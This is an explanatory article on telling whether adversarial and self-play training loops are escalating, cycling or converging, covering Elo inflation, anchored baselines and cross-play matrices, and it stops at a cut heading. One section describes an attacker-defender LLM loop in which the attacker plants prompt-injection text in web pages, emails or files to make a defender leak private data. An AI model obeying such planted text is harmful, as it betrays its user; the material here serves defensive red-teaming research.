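# Measuring whether an adversarial training loop is escalating, cycling or converging

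## What would count as escalating, cycling or converging?

In an adversarial training loop, two or more AI systems, or successive versions of one system, compete, and each side is rewarded for beating an opponent that is also still training. Such loops produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. AI companies now also train language models this way, with one model attacking and another defending, to find and fix security holes. The appeal is that nobody has to write the training problems, because each improvement on one side gives the other a harder problem to solve.

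Each side's score in an adversarial training loop depends on an opponent that is also changing. A steady score could therefore mean that both sides are getting stronger without limit, that they are cycling through the same few strategies, or that they have nearly stopped changing. Anyone deciding whether to continue the training would want to know which is happening.

### How a loop runs

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or against saved copies of itself. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes the simplest version. One agent learns while a frozen copy of it acts as its rival. Once the learner stops improving, it replaces the rival and the next round begins. Some loops also keep old checkpoints, which are frozen versions of an agent saved during training, as opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language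 model write small programs for Core War, a programming game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The first round produces a program that defeats a given starting program, and each later round has to produce one that defeats all its predecessors.

The other common form has two different roles, attacker and defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a large loop of this kind at OpenAI. Much of the attacker's work there is prompt injection: planting text in a web page, an email or a file so that a model reading it obeys the planted text and not its user. One iteration goes roughly like this:

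1. The training system draws a task and picks one defender model from a pool.
2. It chooses a spot where an outsider could plant text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and then submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, the defender if it resists and finishes the task.
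6. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) updates both models.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the defender fail, and it serves the same purpose as a win rate in a game. Some loops update the two sides in turn. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender stays frozen while the attacker trains for a set number of steps, and then they swap. The defender's reward on a hostile request is one minus the attacker's measure of success. Training also includes harmless requests, because otherwise a defender that refused everything would do very well.

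### Why the score inside the loop is uninformative

If both players in a symmetric game improve by the same amount, each still wins about half the time. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place. Leigh Van Valen used the image in 1973 to describe species that must keep adapting to survive among other adapting species. Dawkins and Krebs described the consequence for measurement in *Arms races between and within species* (1979; passage reproduced in Miconi's *The Road to Everywhere*, 2007). Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey, yet they might massacre the Eocene prey.

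Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that a flat score can mean either that both sides have stagnated or that both have improved. A rising score is just as ambiguous, since one side may have improved or the other may have got worse. The same ambiguity applies in attacker-defender loops, although a flat score there need not be 50%.

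A steady win rate between two agents trained against each other can also hide a collapse. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a game of claiming tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. The trained agent beat an opponent that moved at random 73.5% of the time after 8,000 games, but only 21.6% of the time after 12,000. The win rate between the two trained agents stayed near 50% throughout, because each had adapted to the other and could no longer play well against anyone else. This was a single run, but it is enough to show that such a collapse can happen.

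The opposite error is also possible. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes a language-model loop in which a proposer sets search problems and a solver answers them. When the proposer was frozen, the solver's in-game reward climbed quickly to about 0.9. When both trained, the solver's reward rose and later slipped a little. This version still had the highest average score on outside tests, so anyone choosing between the two by in-game reward would have picked the worse one.

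Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless", which is slightly too strong. When Singh repaired the tile game by playing a fifth of the training games against a random opponent, the ten repaired runs showed a moderate correlation (0.47) between win rate inside the loop and win rate against the random player. A correlation like that may help a little in comparing finished runs, but it doesn't show what a single run is doing.

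### Three loops with the same score

Toy examples make the problem exact. Count a draw as half a win, so that two equal players score 50% each.

In the first loop, two players each name a number and the higher number wins. In round 1 each names 10 plus a random digit, in round 2 each names 20 plus a random digit, and so on. The score stays at 50%, but every checkpoint beats every earlier one. For example, the player from round 50 names at least 500, while the player from round 49 names at most 499. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) uses its own "number games" to separate a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external metric. In this loop, the external metric is the size of the number.

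The second loop is rock-paper-scissors between two players, Ann and Bob, who take turns switching strategies. Ann starts with rock and Bob with scissors. Bob switches to paper, Ann to scissors, Bob to rock, Ann to paper, Bob to scissors and Ann to rock, so after six switches they are back where they began. Each switch beats the opponent's current strategy. Each player wins three of the six matchups, so the average is again 50%. But Ann's newest strategy, rock, loses to the paper Bob played five switches earlier.

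Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two groups of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. The strategies of the best players in the two groups completed a cycle in roughly 40 generations, and higher mutation rates or stronger selection generally shortened the cycle.

Explaining the third loop requires three terms from game theory. Rock-paper-scissors is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If an opponent throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the best response is to throw paper every time, which wins 60%, draws 20% and loses 20%, for a score of 70% if a draw counts as half a win. The best response to "always paper" is "always scissors", and two players who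 only ever respond to each other's latest move will cycle like Ann and Bob. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are at equilibrium when they throw each move a third of the time, at random, because every strategy scores exactly 50% against that mixture. As Miconi notes, an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only if players may mix their strategies in this way.

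Now suppose both players start at 60% rock and each halves its distance from the equal mixture every round. Rock falls to 46.7%, then 40%, then 36.7%. The two always play the same mixture, so the score is 50% in every round, while the changes in the mixture shrink toward zero. The late checkpoints also score only about 50% against the early ones, because the equal mixture scores 50% against any opponent. They have still improved, since a best response scores 70% against the first checkpoint but no more than 50% against the equal mixture. Only a measure of exploitability, meaning how much a best response wins beyond the value of the game, detects this improvement.

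Judged by who wins, the collapsed pair in the tile game can't have been a Nash equilibrium, though Singh describes it as one between two over-specialised policies. Green could have won over three quarters of its games against Pink, instead of half, by moving at random. Two agents that no longer put pressure on each other are not necessarily in equilibrium, because their training may just not have found a better strategy.

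### The regimes, and two ways of leaving them

*Escalation* is continuing growth in strength against opponents that do not change. The number-namers escalate.

*Cycling* is a return to strategies used before, so that later checkpoints lose to some earlier ones. Within a single population, it comes from nontransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a two-role loop, attackers face only defenders, so the cycle has to include strategies from both sides. For example, attack 1 defeats defence 1, defence 2 stops attack 1, attack 2 defeats defence 2, and defence 1 stops attack 2. The defender then goes back to defence 1, the attacker goes back to attack 1, and the cycle repeats. Simione and Nolfi work through a four-strategy cycle of this kind and report that cycling was the most common outcome in earlier competitive evolution experiments.

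*Convergence* means that the change in behaviour from round to round shrinks toward zero. It doesn't imply that the resulting behaviour is good. A loop can settle on an equilibrium, as the third toy loop does, or on a pair of mediocre strategies that happen to suit each other.

*Disengagement* is a stall in which one side wins so consistently that neither receives a useful training signal. If every attack fails, they all score zero, and training can't favor a nearly successful attack over a hopeless one. Graded points help because even a side that always loses can lose by less. Miconi scored simulated creatures this way, instead of recording only wins and losses, and never encountered disengagement with them. Disengagement shows up inside the loop as a win rate near 0% or 100%, but a high win rate there doesn't prove that the winner is strong. In one faulty version of the tile game, the learner's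 win rate in self-play reached 97 to 100%, but the finished agent won only 12.6% of its games against random play.

*Running away* means escalation in which a gain in one round leads to larger gains in later rounds. A loop can escalate without running away, though Dawkins and Krebs combine the two in the phrase "unstable runaway escalation". Players who add ten every round, for example, escalate forever at a constant pace. If each player could instead add an amount equal to its current number, the sequence would be 10, 20, 40, 80, and the loop would be running away. Whether a real loop has this feedback depends on how its gains affect the resources and effort behind the next gains. Finding out requires a formal criterion and data on compute.

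A real loop can fit more than one of these categories. Suppose the number game is changed so that the higher number wins only if the gap is more than 50, and rock-paper-scissors decides all closer games. Players who add ten each round and also cycle through rock, paper and scissors to counter each other will lose to some checkpoints from the last five rounds but beat all earlier ones. This loop is escalating slowly while it cycles, and an observer who compares only neighbouring checkpoints will see the cycle but miss the escalation.

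Escalation at a falling rate is harder to classify. If the gains per round are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, halving each time, the total never passes 20. If each gain is instead ten divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains still shrink toward zero, but the total eventually passes any limit. By the definitions above, this second sequence both converges and escalates. *CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of a loop between an attacking and a defending language model. It found that the change per round fell from 23 to 10 percentage points, and interprets this as characteristic of a converging game. That may be right, but two changes are too few to tell whether a loop is about to stop or will keep rising slowly.

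The design of a loop can also cause the slowing by itself. In Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments, the programs got better each round against human-written programs not used in training, while separate runs came to behave increasingly alike. But each new program has to beat all earlier ones, so the latest opponent is one of ten in the tenth round and one of a hundred in the hundredth. The task therefore changes less each round, whether or not the players could still find new strategies. Miconi describes the same effect of keeping old champions as opponents and calls it "ossification".

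Nor do the regimes cover everything. A loop can drift through strategies at random, or decline, as the tile game did.

### How an arms race can end

Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach an optimum and thereby keep the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a mutual local optimum, and their example is flowers and bees. Or the race may cycle continuously without reaching a stable end.

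The middle two are forms of convergence, and the last is cycling. Extinction has no exact counterpart in training, since the losing model stays in the loop, but Miconi considers disengagement the closest equivalent. Cartlidge and Bullock distinguish between cases where one side has found something that has no answer and cases where an answer exists but the other side hasn't discovered it yet. A change in the training could revive the race only in the second case. The list covers only races that end, so it leaves out a loop that is still escalating when the compute runs out.

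### Progress against whom?

Whether a loop is making progress depends on the opponents used for the comparison. Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local progress* means new agents do better than their ancestors against the current opponents. *Historical progress* means they do better against all the opponents the loop has produced so far. *Global progress* means they do better against all possible opponents. Training directly rewards only local progress, and early researchers tended to assume the other two would follow.

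Local progress doesn't guarantee historical progress. Ann and Bob make local progress at every switch but no historical progress. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, similarly warns that a policy can improve against the current pool of opponents while getting worse against an older style. Keeping past champions in an archive and making new agents face them can force historical progress, but it doesn't guarantee global progress. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tried this with predator and prey robots in 1998. The robots trained with an archive were more reliably better than their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to robots trained without one.

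Miconi recounts a theoretical exception proved by Sevan Ficici. If "better" is defined through Nash equilibrium, an agent that is better against every opponent met so far is also better against those not yet met. The proof requires the loop to keep every opponent and compare whole mixtures of strategies, which soon becomes impractical.

Each kind of progress needs its own test. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) describes the usual ones. Matches against opponents from the last few generations measure local progress, and matches against saved opponents from earlier generations measure historical progress. The best available test of global progress is to use opponents from separate training runs, because the agent cannot have adapted to them. Opponents from later in the same run give a further indication. Ratings such as Elo combine many results into one number, which still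 depends on which opponents were chosen.

Global progress can only be estimated, because nobody can list all possible opponents, and even with a good sample, someone must choose how to combine the results. Kumar and colleagues, for example, tested programs against 294 human-written ones. Programs trained for a single round, each against one opponent, collectively defeated or matched 283 of them, but each one alone defeated about 28%.

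## Does a rising rating show that the loop is getting stronger?

Many projects that train through self-play convert match results into a rating and plot it over the course of training. The usual system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for human players. A rising Elo curve can mean that the loop is escalating, but a loop that goes in circles can produce the same curve if each checkpoint plays only the one before it.

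### What an Elo rating predicts

Elo gives each player a number and predicts results from the gap between two numbers:

A's expected score against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win. Equal players each expect 50%, a player who is 100 points ahead expects 64%, and one who is 200 points ahead expects 76%. After each game, both ratings move toward the result:

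new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K scales the rating change after each game and is often 16 or 32. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.36 against one rated 1600, so with K at 32 a win adds about 20 points and a loss subtracts about 12. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Elo predicts a result only from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player changes no prediction (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, 2018). A rating therefore has no meaning until someone fixes one point on the scale. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that volunteers trained through self-play, had a rating near 12,000 in the summer of 2018, which was not comparable with the 4,700 reported for DeepMind's AlphaGo Master. When chut asked about the two numbers on a Go forum (*What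 is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*), another user replied that Leela Zero's scale started from random play and AlphaGo's, as far as he recalled, from a known human level.

### Ratings chained from checkpoint to checkpoint

The formula can be inverted to convert a win rate into a rating gap: 400 × log10(win rate / loss rate). The way to rate a training run with the least compute is to play each checkpoint against its predecessor, calculate the gap and add it to the predecessor's rating. If every checkpoint beats its predecessor 64% of the time, the rating rises by 100 points per checkpoint.

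Now suppose three strategies form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 64% of the time. A loop that always trains against the latest checkpoint goes from A to B to C and back to A.

| Checkpoint | Strategy | Chained rating | Win rate against a frozen copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | B | 100 | 64% |
| 3 | C | 200 | 36% |
| 4 | A | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | B | 400 | 64% |
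| 6 | C | 500 | 36% |
| 7 | A | 600 | 50% |

The chained rating gains 300 points a lap, while the win rate against any fixed opponent returns to its old value. After ten laps, the newest A is the same strategy as the oldest A and loses half of their games, but its rating is 3,000 points higher, which implies that it should lose only about once in 30 million games.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, ran into this problem when they rebuilt DeepMind's AlphaZero for Go at Facebook. They call the chained rating "inflated" because it rises whenever a model beats the one just before it, regardless of its results against earlier ones. They also chained the same run twice, using a model from every 25,000 training steps and then from every 50,000, and the denser chain gave higher ratings. If the results obeyed Elo's formula, the two curves would agree apart from noise, since two gaps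 of 50 points make one gap of 100. Chaining a run at two densities therefore tests whether its ratings add up, with little extra compute.

### Luck in the chain

A chain also accumulates sampling error. Borrmann (2018) simulated this in *Self Elo* for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that volunteers trained in the same way as Leela Zero. In the simulation, each of 100 networks is one point stronger than the last and plays 450 games against its predecessor, 40% of them draws. One match has a standard error of about 13 points. Over 100 matches, the combined error is about 127 points, more than the real gain of 100. A single 450-game match between the last network and the first would measure the same gain with an error of 13.

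This noise pushes the curve down as often as up. A promotion rule biases the curve upward, because it keeps lucky results and discards unlucky ones. AlphaGo Zero accepted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current one, and Leela Zero used a similar gate. A poster in the thread that chut started calculated that a network of exactly equal strength passes such a gate about once in 39 tries. Each lucky pass adds at least 35 points to the rating. If a project tests 200 candidates that are no better than the champion, about five will pass and raise the rating by about 175 points.

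Chess engine programmers know the effect from ordinary software development. The developers of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, accept a change once it has won enough test games against the current version. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains that the gains of accepted changes are overestimated, so the sum of those gains is typically larger than the total gain measured against a fixed older release. One of the developers, mcostalba, once found a total of about half the expected figure (*Stockfish*).

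### Rating all the checkpoints together

The obvious fix is to have each checkpoint play many others, not just its neighbours, and find the ratings that best fit all the results at once. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that such a fit settles when every player's predicted total score equals its actual total. In the three-strategy cycle, after any number of complete laps, each checkpoint scores 50% against a third of the pool, 64% against another third and 36% against the rest, for an average of 50%. Equal ratings predict this average, so every checkpoint gets the same rating and the gain of 300 points a lap disappears. Equal ratings also hide the cycle, because they predict 50% for a match that B wins 64% of the time. Ratings capture only the transitive part of the results, which is the part that a single ranking can explain.

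*SAI* (2019) describes a Go project on a nine-by-nine board that did this on a large scale. Each network played those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away from it. Every fourth network also played a slowly changing panel of 16, and every third played its counterpart from a separate run. That made about 13,000 pairings among 1,000 networks. Still, the last networks had mostly played weaker ones, and their ratings seemed too high. This is a problem for following a run live, because the newest checkpoint is always at the end of the curve.

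### Copies of a beaten opponent

A joint fit can inflate ratings in a second way. If the three-strategy loop stops after its fourth checkpoint, the pool holds two copies of A and one each of B and C. B beats both copies of A, so the fit rates B about 24 points above A, and C 24 points below A. No strategy got stronger, and B is rated higher only because the pool contains an extra opponent that it beats.

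Balduzzi and colleagues give a starker example, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They rate each agent by its average log-odds (the logarithm of its win rate divided by its loss rate), and all three score zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to +1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15. That puts B 400 Elo points ahead of A, although A beats B 99% of the time. An ordinary Elo fit to the same win rates shrinks the gap to about 180 points but still ranks B above A.

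Checkpoints saved close together in a training run often play almost alike. If the loop stalls, the pool fills with one style, and any later checkpoint that happens to beat that style gets a high rating.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to remove this effect. The method finds the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players, knowing every agent's record against every other, each choose a mixture of agents to send into a match. If there are several equilibria, it takes the most even mixture. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the example, the mixture gives A, B and C a third of the weight each. Adding a copy of C splits C's third between the two copies and leaves all the ratings at zero. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating depends on how it does against that agent.

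Tian and colleagues applied the method to their Go run and found a loss of skill between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the chained rating had not shown.

Nash averaging has limitations, including several listed in the paper that introduced it, "Re-evaluating Evaluation". The equilibrium can jump when results change slightly, and in one of the paper's examples an agent's weight drops from a half to zero. The ratings also depend only on the agents in the pool, so they can't reveal a weakness that all of those agents share. The best agents in the pool always have a rating of exactly zero, however strong they are, so a curve of ratings over a run shows how far earlier checkpoints lag behind the leaders, but not how strong the leaders are against anything outside the pool.

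### Anchoring the scale to a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline supplies that tie. Evaluators freeze an opponent, assign it a rating, and rate each checkpoint by its win rate against that opponent. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a standard baseline agent rated at 1000. The paper also warns about rating agents in a tournament, where the ratings of unchanged agents moved considerably when other agents joined or left. Fixing one player's rating in a tournament sets the scale, but copies of an agent can still distort the other players' ratings.

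Tian and colleagues used an earlier network of their own as a baseline, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 Go professionals. The network in training matched this baseline after about a million steps and won 60% of games against it at the end. Results against two weaker baselines, one at the level of a strong amateur and one at the level of a typical professional, showed a similar trend. Improvement against three opponents of such different strength is better evidence of escalation than improvement against any one of them.

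*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating curve that flattened late in training. It rates checkpoints against Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed amount of search per move. Over nine hours late in training, 28 successive measurements averaged 2,373.7 points in the first half and 2,376.7 in the second. Separate matches at two settings gave a gain of 16 points and a loss of 52 between the same two checkpoints. Each of those figures rests on 100 games per checkpoint, where the standard error is nearly 30 points, so neither is strong evidence of a change. The paper concludes that returns were diminishing and leaves open whether more training would have helped.

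Baselines wear out. Once a checkpoint wins nearly every game, further improvement barely shows, and the rating depends on a handful of losses.

| Rating gap to the baseline | Expected win rate | Standard error after 400 games without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17 points |
| 200 | 76% | 20 points |
| 400 | 91% | 30 points |
| 800 | 99% | 88 points |

In a match of 100 games, winning 99 instead of 98 raises the estimated rating gap from 676 to 798 points, and winning all 100 makes it infinite. If training goes well, a random player, like the one Singh used in the tile game, soon loses all or nearly all its games. Human players no longer work as a baseline in chess either. The Stockfish developers say it has become almost impossible to rate their engine on a human scale, because a human would have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it. Between strong engines, frequent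 draws keep the estimated gap small. In the developers' example, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but gives a gap of only 60 points.

The remedy is to test against baselines of different strengths. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It examines 34 chess engines that AI agents wrote, 15 of which came with the agent's own script for estimating the engine's strength. Eleven of the 15 scripts overestimated it, by 200 to 1,100 points. Testing against several strength levels of Stockfish, with at least 100 games at each, most reliably kept estimates near the truth.

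A run that escalates for long enough outgrows any ladder, so someone has to add stronger opponents. In the discussion of Borrmann's simulation, another member of the mailing list proposed that every new network play the current reference network. When the gap grows too large, a stronger network plays outside engines and the older references to fix its rating, then becomes the new reference. This is still a chain, but it has few links. A run that gains 1,200 points and changes its reference every 300 needs four links. With an error of 20 points per link, the total error is about 40 points, compared with 127 for Borrmann's 100 links.

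Changing the reference opponents can itself make the rating jump. *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines* reports a test in which Leela Chess Zero's estimated strength was 185 points higher (give or take 69) against engines near its own level than against engines over 300 points weaker. If its developers had switched from the weaker group to the stronger one halfway through a run, the curve would have risen by 185 points without any training. It is safer to rate the same few checkpoints against both the old baseline and the new one. Any disagreement between the two ratings then comes from the scale rather than from the training loop.

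### Rating attackers and defenders

In a loop with two roles, attackers never play attackers, so there is no single list of match results between checkpoints. Balduzzi and colleagues treat a similar case, agents against tasks, by giving each agent a skill and each task a difficulty and predicting the score from skill minus difficulty. The same method works for attack success rates on the Elo scale, where Elo's formula converts the attacker's rating minus the defender's rating into an expected success rate.

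The success rate inside the loop measures only the difference between the attacker's and defender's ratings. Measuring each rating separately requires testing every new attacker against the same frozen defender, and every new defender against the same frozen attacker or set of attacks.

Suppose the first attacker succeeds against the first defender half the time. The tenth attacker succeeds against the same defender 91% of the time, so the attacking side has gained 400 rating points. The first attacker succeeds only 24% of the time against the tenth defender, so the defending side has gained 200. These ratings imply that the tenth attacker should succeed against the tenth defender 76% of the time. If the actual figure in the training log is close to 76%, one rating per side describes the loop reasonably well. If it is 50%, some of the gains were specific to old opponents. The attacker may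 have found tricks that work only on the first defender, or the new defender may handle new attacks better than its record against old ones suggests.

Both baselines can saturate. Once a defender blocks all the attacks in the frozen set, their success rate stays at zero, and the defender can get better or worse at everything else without changing its rating.

### How far self-play ratings have overstated progress

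Published data from Go and chess projects show how large the inflation can be, and the clearest case is Leela Zero. Its testers regularly matched new versions against a frozen network from the ELF OpenGo project and recalculated the frozen network's rating from each result. The frozen network couldn't improve, yet its rating rose by 882 points in three months. Leela Zero's own rating rose by 1,114 points over the same period, so a poster in chut's thread put the real gain at the difference, 232 points, which is about a fifth of the official gain. Further matches in late August give almost the same proportion.

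The other cases come from Leela Chess Zero. In May 2018, Albert Silver, a contributor to the forum thread *LCZero* (2018), replayed three of its networks against each other over hundreds of games. Later, AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* listed many networks' official self-play ratings beside estimates from matches with conventional engines, with an error of about 20 points between networks.

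| Program and period | Gain in self-play rating | Gain against fixed opponents | Fixed opponents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, 4 May to 30 July 2018 | 1,114 | 232 | Frozen ELF network | chut |
| Leela Chess Zero, network 223 to 253 | 241 | −8 | Network 223 | *LCZero* |
| Leela Chess Zero, network 223 to 303 | 311 | −57 | Network 223 | *LCZero* |
| Leela Chess Zero, network 41350 to 42700 | 247 | 74 | Conventional engines | AlwaysHasIt |
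| Leela Chess Zero, network 42000 to 42700 | 121 | 5 | Conventional engines | AlwaysHasIt |

Lucky promotions probably explain part of the inflation in Leela Zero. They can't explain it in Leela Chess Zero's early networks, because by then the project was accepting every new network, including those that lost to their predecessor. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. If each of the 80 links between networks 223 and 303 had an error of 13 points, the chain would typically be off by about 115 points, but the discrepancy is 368. Something was wrong with the training. Silver noticed that network 303 didn't resist when its older opponent built up attacks on its king, and other posters blamed bugs in the software.

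One poster in the thread objected that the two kinds of match differed. The official matches let the networks choose their own openings, while some testers started games from a short list of standard ones, which hides any progress in choosing openings. That could explain some of the difference in results, but it is harder to see how it could turn a gain of 311 points into a loss.

These cases are not a random sample, because people investigate ratings that look suspicious, and runs with accurate ratings are documented less often. Another contributor to *LCZero* said that for conventional chess engines, self-play ratings correlate very well with results against other programs. In *On engine testing again!*, the Stockfish developer Joona Kiiski counted the exaggeration as an advantage because it makes small improvements easier to detect, though he still wanted tests against other engines before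 a release. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) acknowledges the inflation in Leela Zero's ratings but notes that tests against fixed opponents confirmed real improvement. The developers of Leela Chess Zero settled on using the self-play curve as a sign of a training run's general "health", not as a measure of strength.

### What a widening gap shows

When the in-loop rating climbs faster than the anchored one, some of the in-loop gain isn't carrying over to the anchors, but the loop may still be escalating. Leela Zero was catching up with the ELF network even though its in-loop rating overstated its progress by a factor of five.

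The gap can have several causes. The simplest is a saturated baseline, which flattens the anchored curve even if the loop is escalating faster than before. The win rate against the baseline shows whether it is saturated, since a checkpoint that wins 60% of its games still has plenty of room to improve. Another possibility is that some checkpoints were promoted by luck, which replaying the promotion matches with fresh games will reveal. A third is that a single anchor exploits a weakness that the loop never corrects. One contributor to the Leela Zero discussion suspected that the ELF network did this. Testing against anchors from unrelated programs helps to check for it.

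The two curves can also agree while a serious weakness goes undetected. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of the Go program KataGo on a human scale. It starts from a rating of about 2,738 for KataGo without search, the level of a weak professional, and adds 1,762 points for searching 512 positions per move, a figure that comes from games among KataGo's own networks. The total of 4,500 is over 600 points above the best human. The added points are based on self-play and may be inflated, since the estimate assumes that strength is transitive, as the paper acknowledges. But even a correct rating would describe average results against the opponents in the pool, and the paper's main finding is that an opponent trained specifically against KataGo can beat it.

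If the baseline is sound and the promotions hold up, the remaining explanations are cycling, specialisation against current opponents, and a general decline in strength. Network 303's defeat by network 223 is consistent with all three. Network 303 may be weak only against that older style, or it may have become worse against almost everyone. Distinguishing the two takes results against many checkpoints from different stages of the run, not just one match.

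## What does a tournament between past and present versions show?

A cross-play matrix is a table of results between checkpoints of the two sides. Each row is a checkpoint of one side, each column is a checkpoint of the other, and each cell holds the result when the two play each other. Anyone who saved checkpoints during a run can build the matrix afterwards. It is useful for revealing skills that the loop has lost but much less useful for identifying cycles, and it covers only opponents that the loop itself produced.

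### Building and reading the matrix

In a loop between attackers and defenders, an evaluator picks checkpoints at regular intervals, freezes them and has every attacker play every defender. Each cell in the resulting table records the attacker's win rate, or its attack success rate if the players are language models, as in GPT-Red. In self-play, the same checkpoints are both the rows and the columns, so half the matches are enough, because A's score against B also gives B's score against A.

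The diagonal pairs opponents from the same point in training, so it repeats results already in the training log. Below the diagonal the attacker is newer, and above it the defender is. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, note that two cells are comparable only if they share a row or a column, since otherwise both players have changed. Reading down a column compares successive attackers against one frozen defender, while reading along a row compares successive defenders against one frozen attacker.

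Suppose each side gains 100 Elo points per checkpoint. The attackers' win rates, in percent, are then:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Attacker 2 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 |
| Attacker 3 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 |
| Attacker 4 | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 |
| Attacker 5 | 91 | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 |

The diagonal stays at 50%, but every column rises and every row falls, producing a smooth gradient from 9% at the top right to 91% at the bottom left. This pattern is the sign of historical progress on both sides. If only the attackers had improved, the columns would still rise but each row would be flat.

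Regular cycling produces diagonal bands. The next matrix shows Ann's scores in her rock-paper-scissors loop with Bob, counting a draw as 50. Ann 1 and Bob 1 are the starting strategies, and each later pair comes after Bob switches and then Ann switches.

| | Bob 1 (scissors) | Bob 2 (paper) | Bob 3 (rock) | Bob 4 (scissors) | Bob 5 (paper) | Bob 6 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 (rock) | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
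| Ann 2 (scissors) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Ann 3 (paper) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Ann 4 (rock) | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ann 5 (scissors) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Ann 6 (paper) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Ann wins every game on the diagonal because she always switches last. She draws with Bob's previous strategy, loses to the one before it, and beats the one before that. Wins, draws and losses therefore form parallel stripes.

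When neither side changes, neighbouring cells are identical and form a uniform block. In an example from Cartlidge and Bullock, populations A and B both play rock from generation 50. A switches to paper in generation 55 and B switches to scissors in generation 60. With a checkpoint every three generations, A's scores are:

| | B, gen. 50 | B, gen. 53 | B, gen. 56 | B, gen. 59 | B, gen. 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
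| A, gen. 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A, gen. 53 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A, gen. 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A, gen. 59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A, gen. 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A horizontal border between blocks marks a moment when A changed strategy, and a vertical border marks a moment when B did.

Forgetting shows up when a newer checkpoint does worse than an older one against the same opponent. Here the attackers progress as in the first matrix, except that attackers 4 and 5 can no longer beat the earliest defenders.

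| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Attacker 2 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 |
| Attacker 3 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 |
| Attacker 4 | 41 | 47 | 64 | 50 | 36 |
| Attacker 5 | 38 | 45 | 76 | 64 | 50 |

The diagonal is the same as before, so the training log doesn't show the decline. The decline appears only in the first two columns, where the win rates rise and then drop.

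Some drops in win rate are due to chance. With 100 games per cell, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 7. The fall from 76% to 41% is almost certainly real, but a fall from 76% to 70% may not be. A matrix with 50 rows and 50 columns has 2,450 pairs of vertically neighbouring cells, so even if nothing had changed, about 120 of them would show a drop significant at the 5% level.

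A uniform matrix can also conceal improvement. The earlier pair of players who converge on the equal mixture would have 50% in every cell.

### A cycle that left no bands

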